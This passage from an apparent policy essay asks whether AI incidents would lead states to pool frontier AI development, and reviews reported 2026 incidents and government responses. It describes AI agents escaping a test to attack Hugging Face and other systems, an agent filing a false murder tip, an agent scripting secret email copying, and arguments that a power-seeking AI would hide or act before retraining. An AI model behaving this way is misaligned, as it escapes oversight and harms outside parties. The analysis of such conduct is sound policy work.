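Most of all, other states have to believe that no government ordered the attack. A message or a payment might prove that a government did, but no single document can prove that it did not. Because a government that ordered an attack could blame a rogue AI, other states might not believe one that was telling the truth. Alpert writes in *US v China* that an OpenAI model's intrusion into Australian government servers raised, for the first time, the prospect of AI committing hostile acts without a political decision. Australia is a close American ally, and the intrusion would have been much harder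 to explain if it had been discovered on Chinese servers.

### Why loss of control across borders is the best candidate

The type of incident most likely to lead to joint measures is one that no country could deal with alone. Suppose an AI system escapes from a company and begins running on computers in a dozen countries, and investigators in several of them agree that no government is directing it. Chesterman (2021) points out in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* that AI systems able to cause harm will not stay in one jurisdiction. If one country shut the system down, copies could keep running elsewhere. Each government would also hold only part of the evidence, so even the most secretive would learn something by exchanging it.

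Military strength would be less useful against an escaped AI than against a rival state. A government can threaten to retaliate against another state, but such a threat may not deter software. A larger national AI programme might help with defence, but it would also create more powerful systems that might escape too.

Loss of control also gives governments a reason to act before they have counted the damage. Gomez and colleagues put it on a short list of events that should trigger an immediate international response, alongside the theft of model weights and AI help with weapons of mass destruction. They borrow the idea from the WHO's rules, which require countries to report any case of smallpox. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* describes the same approach and explains that the time to intervene is short and nobody can see the whole path of the risk. When the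 two governments discussed their planned incident channel, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger.

By the MIRI team's criteria, such an event would probably score well on attribution, because the AI itself would have caused the harm rather than being used as a tool. A backlash is also more plausible than after misuse, since better control of customers would not solve the problem. The event might score lower on suddenness if the system spread unnoticed for weeks, and it might not be visceral unless it cut off something people needed. It would clearly meet one of the five conditions that The Option Space drew from past disasters, which is harm across borders. There would be no established institution to turn to.

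Even after this incident, joint measures would still fall far short of pooling. It would be true only in a narrow sense that no state was to blame, because the system would have come from a company whose government had allowed it to operate. Other countries might demand compensation, or inspections of that country's laboratories alone. If the company was American, China could say that the accident proved the need for stricter American regulation and leave its own programme unchanged.

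The measures would also be temporary. Officials could work together until the last copy had stopped, and then go back to competing. States can cooperate on incidents without changing how they compete on AI. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a September 2026 proposal from which the United States kept out export controls on chips.

Before pooling development, governments would have to decide that better procedures in separate laboratories could not prevent the next escape. Many would resist that conclusion, since each could tell itself that its own developers were more careful. This is the belief behind the "saviour premium" in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Companies also have few shared procedures for a crisis. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that individual developers have set clear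 points at which they will tighten their own safeguards, but that in a crisis they would hold some critical conversations with one another for the first time.

Governments that accepted the conclusion could still halt frontier development instead of pooling it, which would avoid the argument over votes and ownership. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, written after the incidents of July 2026, notes that companies and countries could slow down together only if they could verify that the others were keeping to the agreement.

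Governments would prefer a joint project to a halt if they thought they needed more advanced AI to deal with the escaped system and did not trust any one state to build it. That seems possible, but it would take a very specific kind of accident, in which the system overcame existing defences but acted slowly enough for a shared laboratory to produce something better.

### Harms that arrive gradually

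All of these types involve a recognisable event. A common objection is that AI will do most of its harm gradually, so there will be no moment when governments feel they must act. People may get used to each problem before the next arrives, and experiments on gradual change give this worry some support.

Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for harms that affect many people at a low level and have no clear beginning or end. They cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. At its peak, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing about 6,700 sexual images an hour of people who had not consented. No single conversation or image would justify an emergency meeting of governments, but a threshold based on the total would be exceeded continuously.

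Small harms may still build political pressure for action. The blog post *Warning shots* argues that concern about AI has grown for more than 15 years without a catastrophe, and very quickly since the start of 2026. It suggests that job losses, or incidents that do little damage but attract attention, could be enough. One contributor to an older discussion, *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, expected many failures that would look like malice, such as AI employees embezzling money and AI soldiers deserting, and thought these would convince most people that there was a serious problem. Each real failure also makes it easier to ask for action because, as *Preparing for a warning shot* notes, campaigners can ask governments to respond to something that has already gone wrong rather than to a forecast.

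Monitoring can turn a gradual harm into an event. Banks track fraud losses and raise the alarm when they pass a limit. Gomez and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI, with an abnormal change in the rate or severity of a harm as the trigger. Companies would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, currently report overlapping but different kinds of psychological harm.

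The reply is convincing about public concern but less so about pooling. Voters who have lost jobs or found fake images of their children will mostly want help from their own government, which can tax companies, ban products or retrain workers without consulting a rival. Gradual harms also reach countries at different times, while pooling requires several governments to be ready at once. These harms may mainly help by preparing people for a later, more sudden incident, so that fewer of them dismiss it as a freak accident. In its essay, the MIRI team accepts that governments might reach effective rules through many small steps like these, but asks whether there is enough time.

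## How severe an AI disaster would have to be

Governments might forget a small AI incident within weeks. A much worse one would frighten them more, but it might also leave them less able to respond. This is the severity dilemma: small incidents may be too weak to move states, while very large ones may destroy the capacity, trust or time that pooling needs. The argument has three premises:

- Political will to act rises with the harm an incident does.
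- Beyond some level of harm, governments become less able to negotiate, verify and pay for an agreement.
- More severe incidents tend to come from more capable systems, so less time remains afterwards to prevent something worse.

If these are right, the incident most likely to lead to pooling is a bad one, but not the worst.

### Whether more harm creates more will

Political will depends only weakly on how much harm an event causes. Chernobyl led to two treaties after spreading fallout across Europe, while Fukushima, which did most of its damage in Japan, led to none. But Sputnik changed American policy within months without hurting anyone, and governments have not prepared properly for the next pandemic even though COVID-19 killed millions. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* notes that they have since done little to stockpile protective equipment, monitor wastewater or clean the air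 in buildings.

People respond to the danger they perceive, which may not match the damage done or the system's capability. Suppose an outdated AI model gives wrong drug doses in hundreds of hospitals. Many patients would die, but experts would learn little about advanced AI from the accident. Now suppose engineers catch a new model copying its own weights to an outside server and stop it within minutes. Nobody would be hurt, but this model might be far more dangerous than the one used in the hospitals. The public would probably be more alarmed by the hospital deaths, while many AI researchers would probably be more alarmed by the escape attempt.

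A near miss can even reassure people. In a comment quoted under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, the writer Gwern points out that one person may conclude disaster was close, while another may conclude the danger was exaggerated because nothing bad happened. He compares this to industrial accidents, where investigators often find a long series of earlier faults that people had learned to ignore.

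Will also has to point towards a joint project, and a deadly incident could increase support for a national programme just as much.

### When a disaster leaves governments less able to act

The MIRI team warns in its essay that if a severe pandemic exhausted governments without slowing AI development much, the time to act could run out before governments recovered.

Verification is especially easy to disrupt. In March 2020 the United States and Russia suspended inspections of each other's nuclear forces because of COVID-19. They never resumed them, because relations had collapsed by the time it was safe to travel. That system already had trained inspectors and agreed procedures. Starting inspections of AI laboratories during an emergency would be much harder than keeping an existing system running.

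Still, some of the most ambitious international institutions were negotiated during a catastrophe, the Second World War. Delegates designed the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in July 1944, and 50 countries signed the UN Charter in June 1945. The United States, which led both efforts, had escaped most of the physical destruction. So the total damage may matter less than whether it cripples the states that would have to organise and pay for an agreement.

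Uneven damage would also make pooling harder. If an AI disaster wrecked the American economy and left China's largely intact, the United States might fear that any joint project would make its weakness permanent, and China might see no need for one.

### Whether the worst incidents come last

A more capable AI system can do more kinds of damage, and its existence usually means that even more powerful systems are closer. But the harm also depends on who is using a system and what they have connected it to. A terrorist might need only a model that is good at biology, and a mediocre system could kill many people if it controlled enough medical equipment. Such disasters could happen while more powerful systems were still far off. On the other hand, a very capable system might cause only a minor incident because someone caught it early.

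How much time is left after a disaster also depends on what it destroys. For example, a war that stopped Taiwan's factories from making advanced chips would slow AI development considerably. The premise therefore describes a tendency at best, and it fits disasters caused by loss of control better than those caused by misuse.

### A worked illustration

Each incident below gets an invented score between 0 and 1 for political will, for governments' remaining capacity, and for whether enough time is left. The scores are multiplied on the assumption that an agreement needs all three, so plenty of one cannot make up for having none of another.

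| Incident | Will | Capacity | Time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.9 | About 0.04 |
| Major | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | About 0.19 |
| Extreme | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | About 0.07 |

Greater severity makes pooling more likely only while political will grows by a larger factor than capacity and time together shrink. From the minor incident to the major one, will grows eightfold, while capacity and time together shrink by a little under half. From the major incident to the extreme one, will only doubles, while capacity and time together shrink by about four-fifths.

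Preparation would help most after the extreme disaster. If governments had already built the Off Switch that Barnett and Scher propose and made an emergency plan, capacity might rise from 0.3 to 0.5. The score for time might also rise to 0.5, since there would be less left to build. The product would then be 0.20, slightly higher than in an unprepared world after the major disaster. After the minor incident, even perfect capacity and unlimited time would give only 0.05, because hardly anyone would want to act. Persuading people beforehand would do more. If it raised will from 0.05 to 0.15, the product would be about 0.13.

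A near miss kills no one and leaves capacity intact, at 0.95. Time is 0.5 because the system was advanced. If the near miss created as much will as the major disaster, the product would be 0.19, as high as the disaster's. But if people took it as reassurance and will stayed at 0.05, the product would be only about 0.02.

This calculation doesn't show that a middling disaster is most likely to lead to pooling, because that result depends on the assumed starting numbers. If will after the minor incident were 0.25, the product would be 0.21, higher than for the major one. If capacity and time after the extreme disaster were both 0.6, it would score highest, at 0.29. The scores also affect one another, since frightened governments can find more money and staff. The calculation also leaves out trust, which matters because in the payoff example with two racing states, each could be badly frightened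 and still race because it expected the other to.

### Why a clear warning may never come

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that we should expect a disaster severe enough to make states act but small enough to survive. In the book's online supplement, If Anyone Builds It, they argue that damage does not grow in proportion to capability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. They also argue that a superintelligence that turned against people would not make a clumsy mistake that gave them a chance to shut it down. Any disaster that people could learn from would therefore almost certainly involve a much weaker AI.

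People might learn the wrong lesson from a disaster. If a terrorist had tricked a model into helping to make a weapon, AI companies could say that the model wasn't capable enough to detect the trick, and that the solution was to build a more capable one.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think the world has already ignored events that people once expected to cause alarm. *The Lemoine Effect*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, lists several, including a Microsoft chatbot that wrote about engineering deadly viruses and a Sakana AI research system that tried to change its own code to get more time for a task. These incidents were easy to dismiss because the systems were weak and nobody knows whether they were doing more than playing a role. Similar incidents then stopped attracting attention.

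In the Lemoine effect, the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, and others correctly reject it. By the time the technology has improved enough to justify the alarm, people have learned not to take it seriously. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who drew ridicule for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient.

Even an unmistakable disaster might teach developers little. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it. NASA's engineers, by contrast, knew how every part of their spacecraft worked. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, they could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded.

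Yudkowsky and Soares allow that politicians who were already prepared might use a minor AI disaster to ban the development of superintelligence. They note that after the attacks of September 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. They want a halt and do not recommend an international AI coalition, although they say such a coalition could in theory learn from accidents as NASA did.

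Their August 2025 claim that the world has done nothing is too strong now that the United States and China have announced an incident channel, although that is still a small response. The prediction that no useful disaster will come is harder to test. It assumes that few systems will be powerful enough to do great harm but still weak enough to lose.

### Whether a dangerous AI would hide

A system that wanted power might also avoid giving a warning. One contributor to *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* argued that there is only a narrow range between an AI too stupid to frighten people and one too clever to fail at taking over. A system within that range would probably realise this and wait until it was stronger. The contributor gave something like a 5 per cent chance that one would gamble anyway, perhaps because it had little to gain from waiting, and fail.

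Another participant replied that the range looks narrow only if the failure has to involve something like taking over a country. An AI would need far less ability than that to kill many people, or to frighten those who heard about it. The same person put the chance that every AI system would want to take over the world at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent, and expected many systems to fail visibly in pursuit of smaller aims. A third participant suggested that a system might attack the data centre it was running on because it did not understand that this would shut it down.

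*Preparing for a warning shot* adds that companies often retrain and replace their models. A system that expected to lose its present goals in the next update would have a reason to act early, even with a poor chance of success. Today's models are also very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, so one might overestimate itself. But the post acknowledges that a system confident of passing on its goals to its successors would have less reason to hurry.

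These replies give reason to expect some visible failures, but not to expect that people will understand them in time. The participant who expected many failures also suggested that developers would gradually eliminate the obvious ones, leaving only those in which a treacherous AI waits patiently to act. Fewer serious incidents after a few bad years could mean that AI was safer or that only the better-hidden problems remained. Officials would find it hard to justify a joint project during such a quiet period.

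In 2022, Soares himself recorded an argument against pessimism about governments, which is that people who understand the risks will be more senior by the time governments need their advice. A commenter on his post pointed to California's campaigners for more housing, who became much better at dealing with the state government over about ten years. But Soares doubted that sensible advisers have much influence. The argument also works only if the decisive incident is still years away.

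### Depending on the system that failed

Even a government that recognised the danger might find it hard to shut down the AI system behind a serious incident, because hospitals, banks and armies might already rely on it. Switching it off would immediately harm identifiable people, while experts would disagree about the risk of leaving it on. A patch would look like a reasonable compromise even if nobody knew whether it fixed the cause.

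Aviation authorities let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash, in October 2018, while Boeing worked on the plane's software. They grounded it around the world in March 2019, after a second crash brought the death toll to 346. Airlines could manage without the plane because it made up a small part of their fleets. A government would find it much harder to withdraw an AI model if most offices used it and the alternatives had the same flaw.

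Dependence on existing systems is a weaker objection to halting the development of new ones than to shutting existing ones down. A government could ban further training but let hospitals keep using an older model. Stopping development would be harder if the newest model were also the best defence against whatever had gone wrong. Doctors might need it to design a vaccine, or security agencies might need it to find an escaped system. States that relied more heavily on AI would also lose more from a shutdown, and would probably ask for better terms before joining a pooled project. As people use AI for more things, accidents could become more severe and stopping could become more disruptive.

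### Hoping for a disaster, staging one or exaggerating one

Some people working on AI hope for a disaster. NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that Russell, a computer scientist, said the unnamed head of an AI company had told him a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. The remark is second-hand, but others have heard similar ones. The blog post *Warning shots* calls such remarks "grim" and asks readers to imagine telling the public that experts had known of the danger but thought people too stupid to understand it until some of them died.

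Holly Elmore is equally blunt: "I will never hope for a disaster." She works to prevent disasters and thinks looking for the benefits of failure distracts from that. A commenter on her essay suggested hoping instead for "windows of opportunity", which need not involve anyone's death. That is better, unless it is the same wish in politer words. Predicting that governments will act only after a disaster is different from wanting one, and it is reasonable to prepare for an accident while trying to prevent it. But an executive who believes only regulation can avert the worst outcomes could support regulation now.

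Staging a disaster would be indefensible. It would endanger people without their consent for a political benefit that might never come. A rival state might also mistake it for an attack and retaliate. If the truth came out, governments would have good reason to doubt the next genuine warning. Knowingly leaving a dangerous flaw in place to prove a point would be wrong for the same reasons. Openly fictional scenarios are different because they deceive nobody. A commenter on *Warning shots* argued that a warning must be visceral but need not be real, and gave the example of *Slaughterbots*, a short film about tiny killer drones.

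People are more likely to be tempted to exaggerate, because they may sincerely believe that the danger is great. *Preparing for a warning shot* mentions claims that AI companies' researchers have already overstated signs of misbehaviour in their models, perhaps to encourage caution. Companies can also have commercial reasons to play incidents down. Both practices make it harder for outsiders to judge later reports, and by the logic of the Lemoine effect, an exaggerated warning can lead people to take a later, accurate one less seriously.

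Using a crisis in this way can damage trust for years, as it did after the invasion of Iraq. The American and British governments justified the invasion partly by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which turned out to be false. Ten years later, when Britain's prime minister, David Cameron, asked Parliament to support military action over chemical weapons in Syria, he admitted that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and he lost the vote. An exaggerated account of an AI incident could do similar damage abroad, where Chinese officials already tend to see American proposals for limits as a trap. Members of a joint project would have to rely on one another's technical evidence for years, and they would be less willing to do so if they had joined because of a false report.

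## How national governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 did little damage compared with Chernobyl or COVID-19. OpenAI called one of them "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world", according to *Part 2*, from the opinion newsletter AND Magazine. By early December the American government had mostly asked AI companies to police themselves. China and the European Union had written rules for AI emergencies before the incidents.

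### What happened

In April Anthropic limited the release of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Officials could see what hackers might soon be able to do, though nothing had gone wrong.

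The best-known break-in began with an OpenAI test of how well AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, could hack. OpenAI believed the test environment was sealed, but between 11 and 13 July about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to do better on the test. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they reached some internal datasets and credentials, and CTech adds that they compromised accounts at four other companies. Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, says the agents also took control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

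Anthropic then disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests between April and July. In September it reported a fourth case, from January. OODA Loop's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* notes that a company-wide check had missed this case. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches. According to MacDonald (2026), in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said nothing about agents that had hijacked a German wiki forum until Reuters reported the incident. An OpenAI model also got into Australian government servers, in a case involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

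The incidents continued in the autumn. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). In November OpenAI described an agent that had written but never run scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient.

Nobody has reported a death from these incidents, and the known damage was well below WannaCry's. The harm was mostly stolen data and passwords, and people were alarmed mainly because nobody had told the agents to steal them.

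News of incidents also tended to come out late. The security company Manifold counted 59 publicly reported incidents of agents doing unintended harm between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the median delay before disclosure as 70 days, and fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause. Few incidents disclosed so late could be focusing events in Birkland's sense. The Hugging Face attack came out much faster because, as with Chernobyl, the damage reached someone outside. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI had admitted, or by some accounts even noticed, that its agents were responsible.

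### What governments did

The main measures fall into four groups: voluntary restraint, ordinary regulation, crackdowns (emergency domestic restrictions) and national programmes (frontier development that a state leads or takes over for its own security).

| Measure | Date | Kind | Legal force | Connection with the incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Regulation | One way to meet binding duties | Came earlier |
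| China's AI emergency guidelines | September 2025 | Regulation | Guidance | Came earlier |
| California's frontier AI law | Signed September 2025 | Regulation | Binding | Came earlier |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Regulation | Binding from January 2027 | Came earlier |
| American pre-release reviews | 2 June 2026 | Voluntary restraint | None for companies | Response to Mythos |
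| Suspension of Anthropic's models | June 2026 | Crackdown | Compulsory, for about two weeks | Response to hacking abilities |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary restraint | None | Partly a response to the break-ins |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation | Confirmed 30 September 2026 | Regulation | Uses existing powers | Reportedly began before OpenAI's disclosure |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October 2026 | Coordination, with some aims of a national programme | Directs federal agencies | Partly a response |

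The last column is partly guesswork, since officials rarely give a single reason for what they do. But at least four of the nine measures existed before Mythos, so counting every AI rule in force at the end of 2026 as a response would greatly exaggerate the effect of the incidents.

### Washington's reaction to Mythos

Donald Trump's administration had tried to keep AI regulation to a minimum. On 2 June, after two months of alarm about Mythos, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets a classified threshold for which models qualify. The order expressly rules out using the scheme to create a licensing system.

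Earlier drafts of the order went further. One would have made the reviews compulsory, and another allowed 90 days for them. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the White House cancelled a signing in May because Trump feared the order would make American companies lose their lead over China. Officials wrote the order because Mythos alarmed them, but they seem to have weakened it because they were also worried about China.

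OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to government testing in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined before the order, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. OpenAI responded to the order by asking for compulsory tests. The Decoder suspects a commercial motive as well as a concern for safety, because compulsory reviews would favour rich companies and might keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

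Even compulsory reviews might not have prevented the July attack. The agents escaped during a company's own tests, and a review that begins a month before release can easily come after such tests.

Later in June the Commerce Department issued Anthropic a binding order on foreigners' access to its two most capable models. Accounts of the result differ. DW reports that Anthropic had to withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos, while Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) mentions only the suspension of Fable from public release. Two weeks later Anthropic and the government agreed to make Fable available again, with a new safeguard that Anthropic admitted would block some harmless requests. OpenAI also temporarily held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

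This was the clearest crackdown of the year, and it came before the Hugging Face attack. The government was worried about what hackers might do with the models, so it controlled who could use them. An American administration can evidently stop the release of a frontier model within days and reverse that decision almost as quickly.

Hugging Face used a model from the Chinese firm Z.ai to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Alex Stamos, who works for a software security company, blamed White House restrictions for making American models harder to use for defence. One example doesn't prove that the restrictions were a mistake, but it gives officials a reason to think that restraint at home helps China.

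### From the break-in to the accord

The administration and the industry had already been arguing for weeks about how to respond to the new models' hacking abilities when OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The main federal response was an accord that Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, eleven weeks after the attack. Under the accord, the companies would set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check them, and have a committee of each company's board read the results.

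Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies that it is not legally binding. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line in the text that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. The article describes the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, and mentions opposition to data centres in both parties. Congressional elections were five weeks away, so Trump might have wanted such an agreement even if no agent had escaped.

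The companies signed the accord during a scare, but work on it continued after attention moved on. On 3 December, two months after the signing, officials met the companies again and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form an internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards by 31 January 2027. The controls are supposed to ensure that models do not get into computer systems "in unexpected ways", plainly a response to the summer's break-ins. However, the companies face no legal penalty under the accord for missing the deadlines.

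The Federal Trade Commission can take legal action against companies that break consumer protection or competition law. On 30 September, an official confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so that incident cannot have prompted it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

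On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Despite its name, the Force deals with AI in general. Five days earlier, Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days, or until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. Its members include the Pentagon's head of research and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) says the Force will also look at how companies report AI break-ins and whether the government could respond better under existing law.

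Its stated purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World". Clayton's summary, quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, was "The risk of not being first is high." In November, the Justice Department announced a separate task force with a similar outlook. Its founding memorandum, summarised in Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), directs it to protect American leadership from foreign states and criminals, and to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

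I would still not call the Force a national programme. It has no laboratory and builds no models, and companies keep their own. By contrast, the research agency Eisenhower created four months after Sputnik had its own projects to fund. But the Force puts an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy and brings in the Pentagon, so a president who later wanted a national programme could build on it. No comparable office exists for merging American AI development with any other country's, even though Washington had announced AI talks with Beijing only the month before.

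### A warning about encryption

On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, but said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to encryption that can resist quantum computers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large technology companies backed the advice in a joint statement.

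Days earlier, Anthropic had published a possible line of attack on lattice cryptography, a family of methods used in some of the new quantum-resistant standards. The company described the work as theoretical, with no practical effect on today's systems. Nobody outside the agencies knows whether their warning referred to it. The NSA's guidance left those standards unchanged.

Like Mythos, this was a jump in capability that caused no harm. The published guidance covered replacing old encryption, which is sensible advice for anyone running a network, but it did not address the AI research. The MIRI Technical Governance Team had expected cyber incidents to produce this response.

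### State laws and bills in Congress

California and New York had passed laws before the incidents. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. The Hugging Face attack probably would not have triggered California's 24-hour rule, since stolen credentials do not usually put lives at risk.

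By November, Congress had many proposals but had not passed a general law on frontier AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the main ones. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, and it has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would require audits and incident reports, and would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", including inside the company. That power would give future crackdowns a clear legal basis and cover the internal testing that the June order misses.

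In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. It is the closest proposal in Congress to the national moratorium that Hausenloy and colleagues imagined as a first step towards their consortium. Another bill, which resembles David Tan's liability proposal, would make developers and operators liable when their agents hack someone. But American courts could do little to slow a Chinese developer.

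Democrats won both houses in the November elections, so they will decide which bills come to a vote, but Trump can veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring expect openings for legislation but cannot say when or how much. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits and the electricity costs of data centres. Voters notice their electricity bills more than a breach at Hugging Face, so a Congress that wants to look active on AI could spend months on data centres without addressing frontier safety.

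### China, Europe, Britain and Australia

China prepared for AI emergencies before a well-known one had occurred there. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Guidelines followed in September, setting out ten categories of incident, four levels of severity and four phases of response, from prevention to recovery.

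*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* takes this as evidence that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks, but finds that China's existing rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. It recommends requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safeguards. The plan is therefore broader than the rules under it. Still, the plan shows that a government can prepare for an AI disaster without first suffering one, which supports Boin and 't Hart's view that crises are not necessary for policy change. But China prepared a domestic emergency system, so if a Chinese model escaped, Beijing would have a ready-made way to handle it alone.

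The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face attack. It lists loss of control among four catastrophic risks. Companies that sign it promise to set risk levels for their models, including at least one level that no current model has reached. Companies that don't sign must still show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties in some other way. This gives European officials firmer powers than the White House accord gives American ones, but most of the laboratories they would want to inspect are in the United States.

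Britain responded more by publishing evidence than by making law. On 4 August its AI Security Institute disclosed that agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions in its own tests. One had created fake online identities to get into secure systems (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI Agents Implicated in New Security Breaches*). A government that can find such behaviour itself depends less on what companies choose to reveal. In September a parliamentary committee, which can only recommend laws, called for a single AI regulator with legal powers. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* links the committee's report to biometric data and deepfakes, not to escaped agents.

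Australia was in the weakest position because its servers were the target, while OpenAI and its records were American. The Australian government can investigate what happened on those servers and set conditions for selling AI in Australia, but it needs help from OpenAI or the US government to examine how the company trains and tests its agents. Countries in that position have the most obvious reason to want an international inspectorate, but they have no frontier programme of their own to pool.

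### The companies' own pauses

Developers usually moved before governments did. Anthropic restricted Mythos about two months before Trump's order. It paused training in late July and built a tool that monitors a model's actions and blocks apparent escape attempts. OpenAI promised more isolated test environments and stricter checks on its models' behaviour. In August it paused some of its work on a new model, Astra, whose hacking abilities it thought might be critical. Axios reported that OpenAI had also halted for two weeks the training of its latest models for deployment. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training again in late September after its agents had probed American government websites.

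People inside the industry asked for more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that development had to slow down. Employees of AI companies called for restraint in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", though it did not commit their employers to anything. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would welcome safety requirements. Both companies did stop some training, so Hindustan Times is too harsh when it calls such appeals theatre and complains that the companies never follow through. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again, and neither could be sure that its competitors would wait.

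The order of events makes it hard to argue that small incidents push states towards taking frontier AI out of private control. A company that admits a mistake, pauses for a few weeks and announces new safeguards gives officials a reason to leave it in charge. It also helps to close what Kingdon called the policy window, the period when a major change in policy is possible. The main exception was in June, when the government forced a company to withdraw a model it had wanted to sell.

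## What states agreed with one another after the incidents of 2026

The US government was negotiating with China while asking its own AI companies to police themselves. By the end of November, the two governments had announced a regular dialogue on AI and an incident channel, and an American official had described a further understanding about military decisions. The table counts the days from 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems.

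| Date in 2026 | Days after the disclosure | Event | Already planned before July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–15 May | About two months before | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold an AI dialogue | Yes |
| 19–20 September | 65–66 | Washington proposes an AI alert system at trade talks | The idea was around, but no proposal was public |
| 23 September | 69 | The UN Security Council discusses AI | Unclear |
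| 24–25 September | 70–71 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington, and the White House announces the dialogue and channel | The summit and dialogue were, the channel wasn't |
| 10 November | 117 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes the agenda | No |
| 16 November | 123 | Washington tightens its limits on Chinese access to AI chips | No |
| 19 November | 126 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | The summit they were attending was |
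| 20 November | 127 | Bessent reports an understanding on military AI | No |

### The Security Council session

France convened the Security Council session during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. The speakers included Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that it faced a threat "none can contain alone", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

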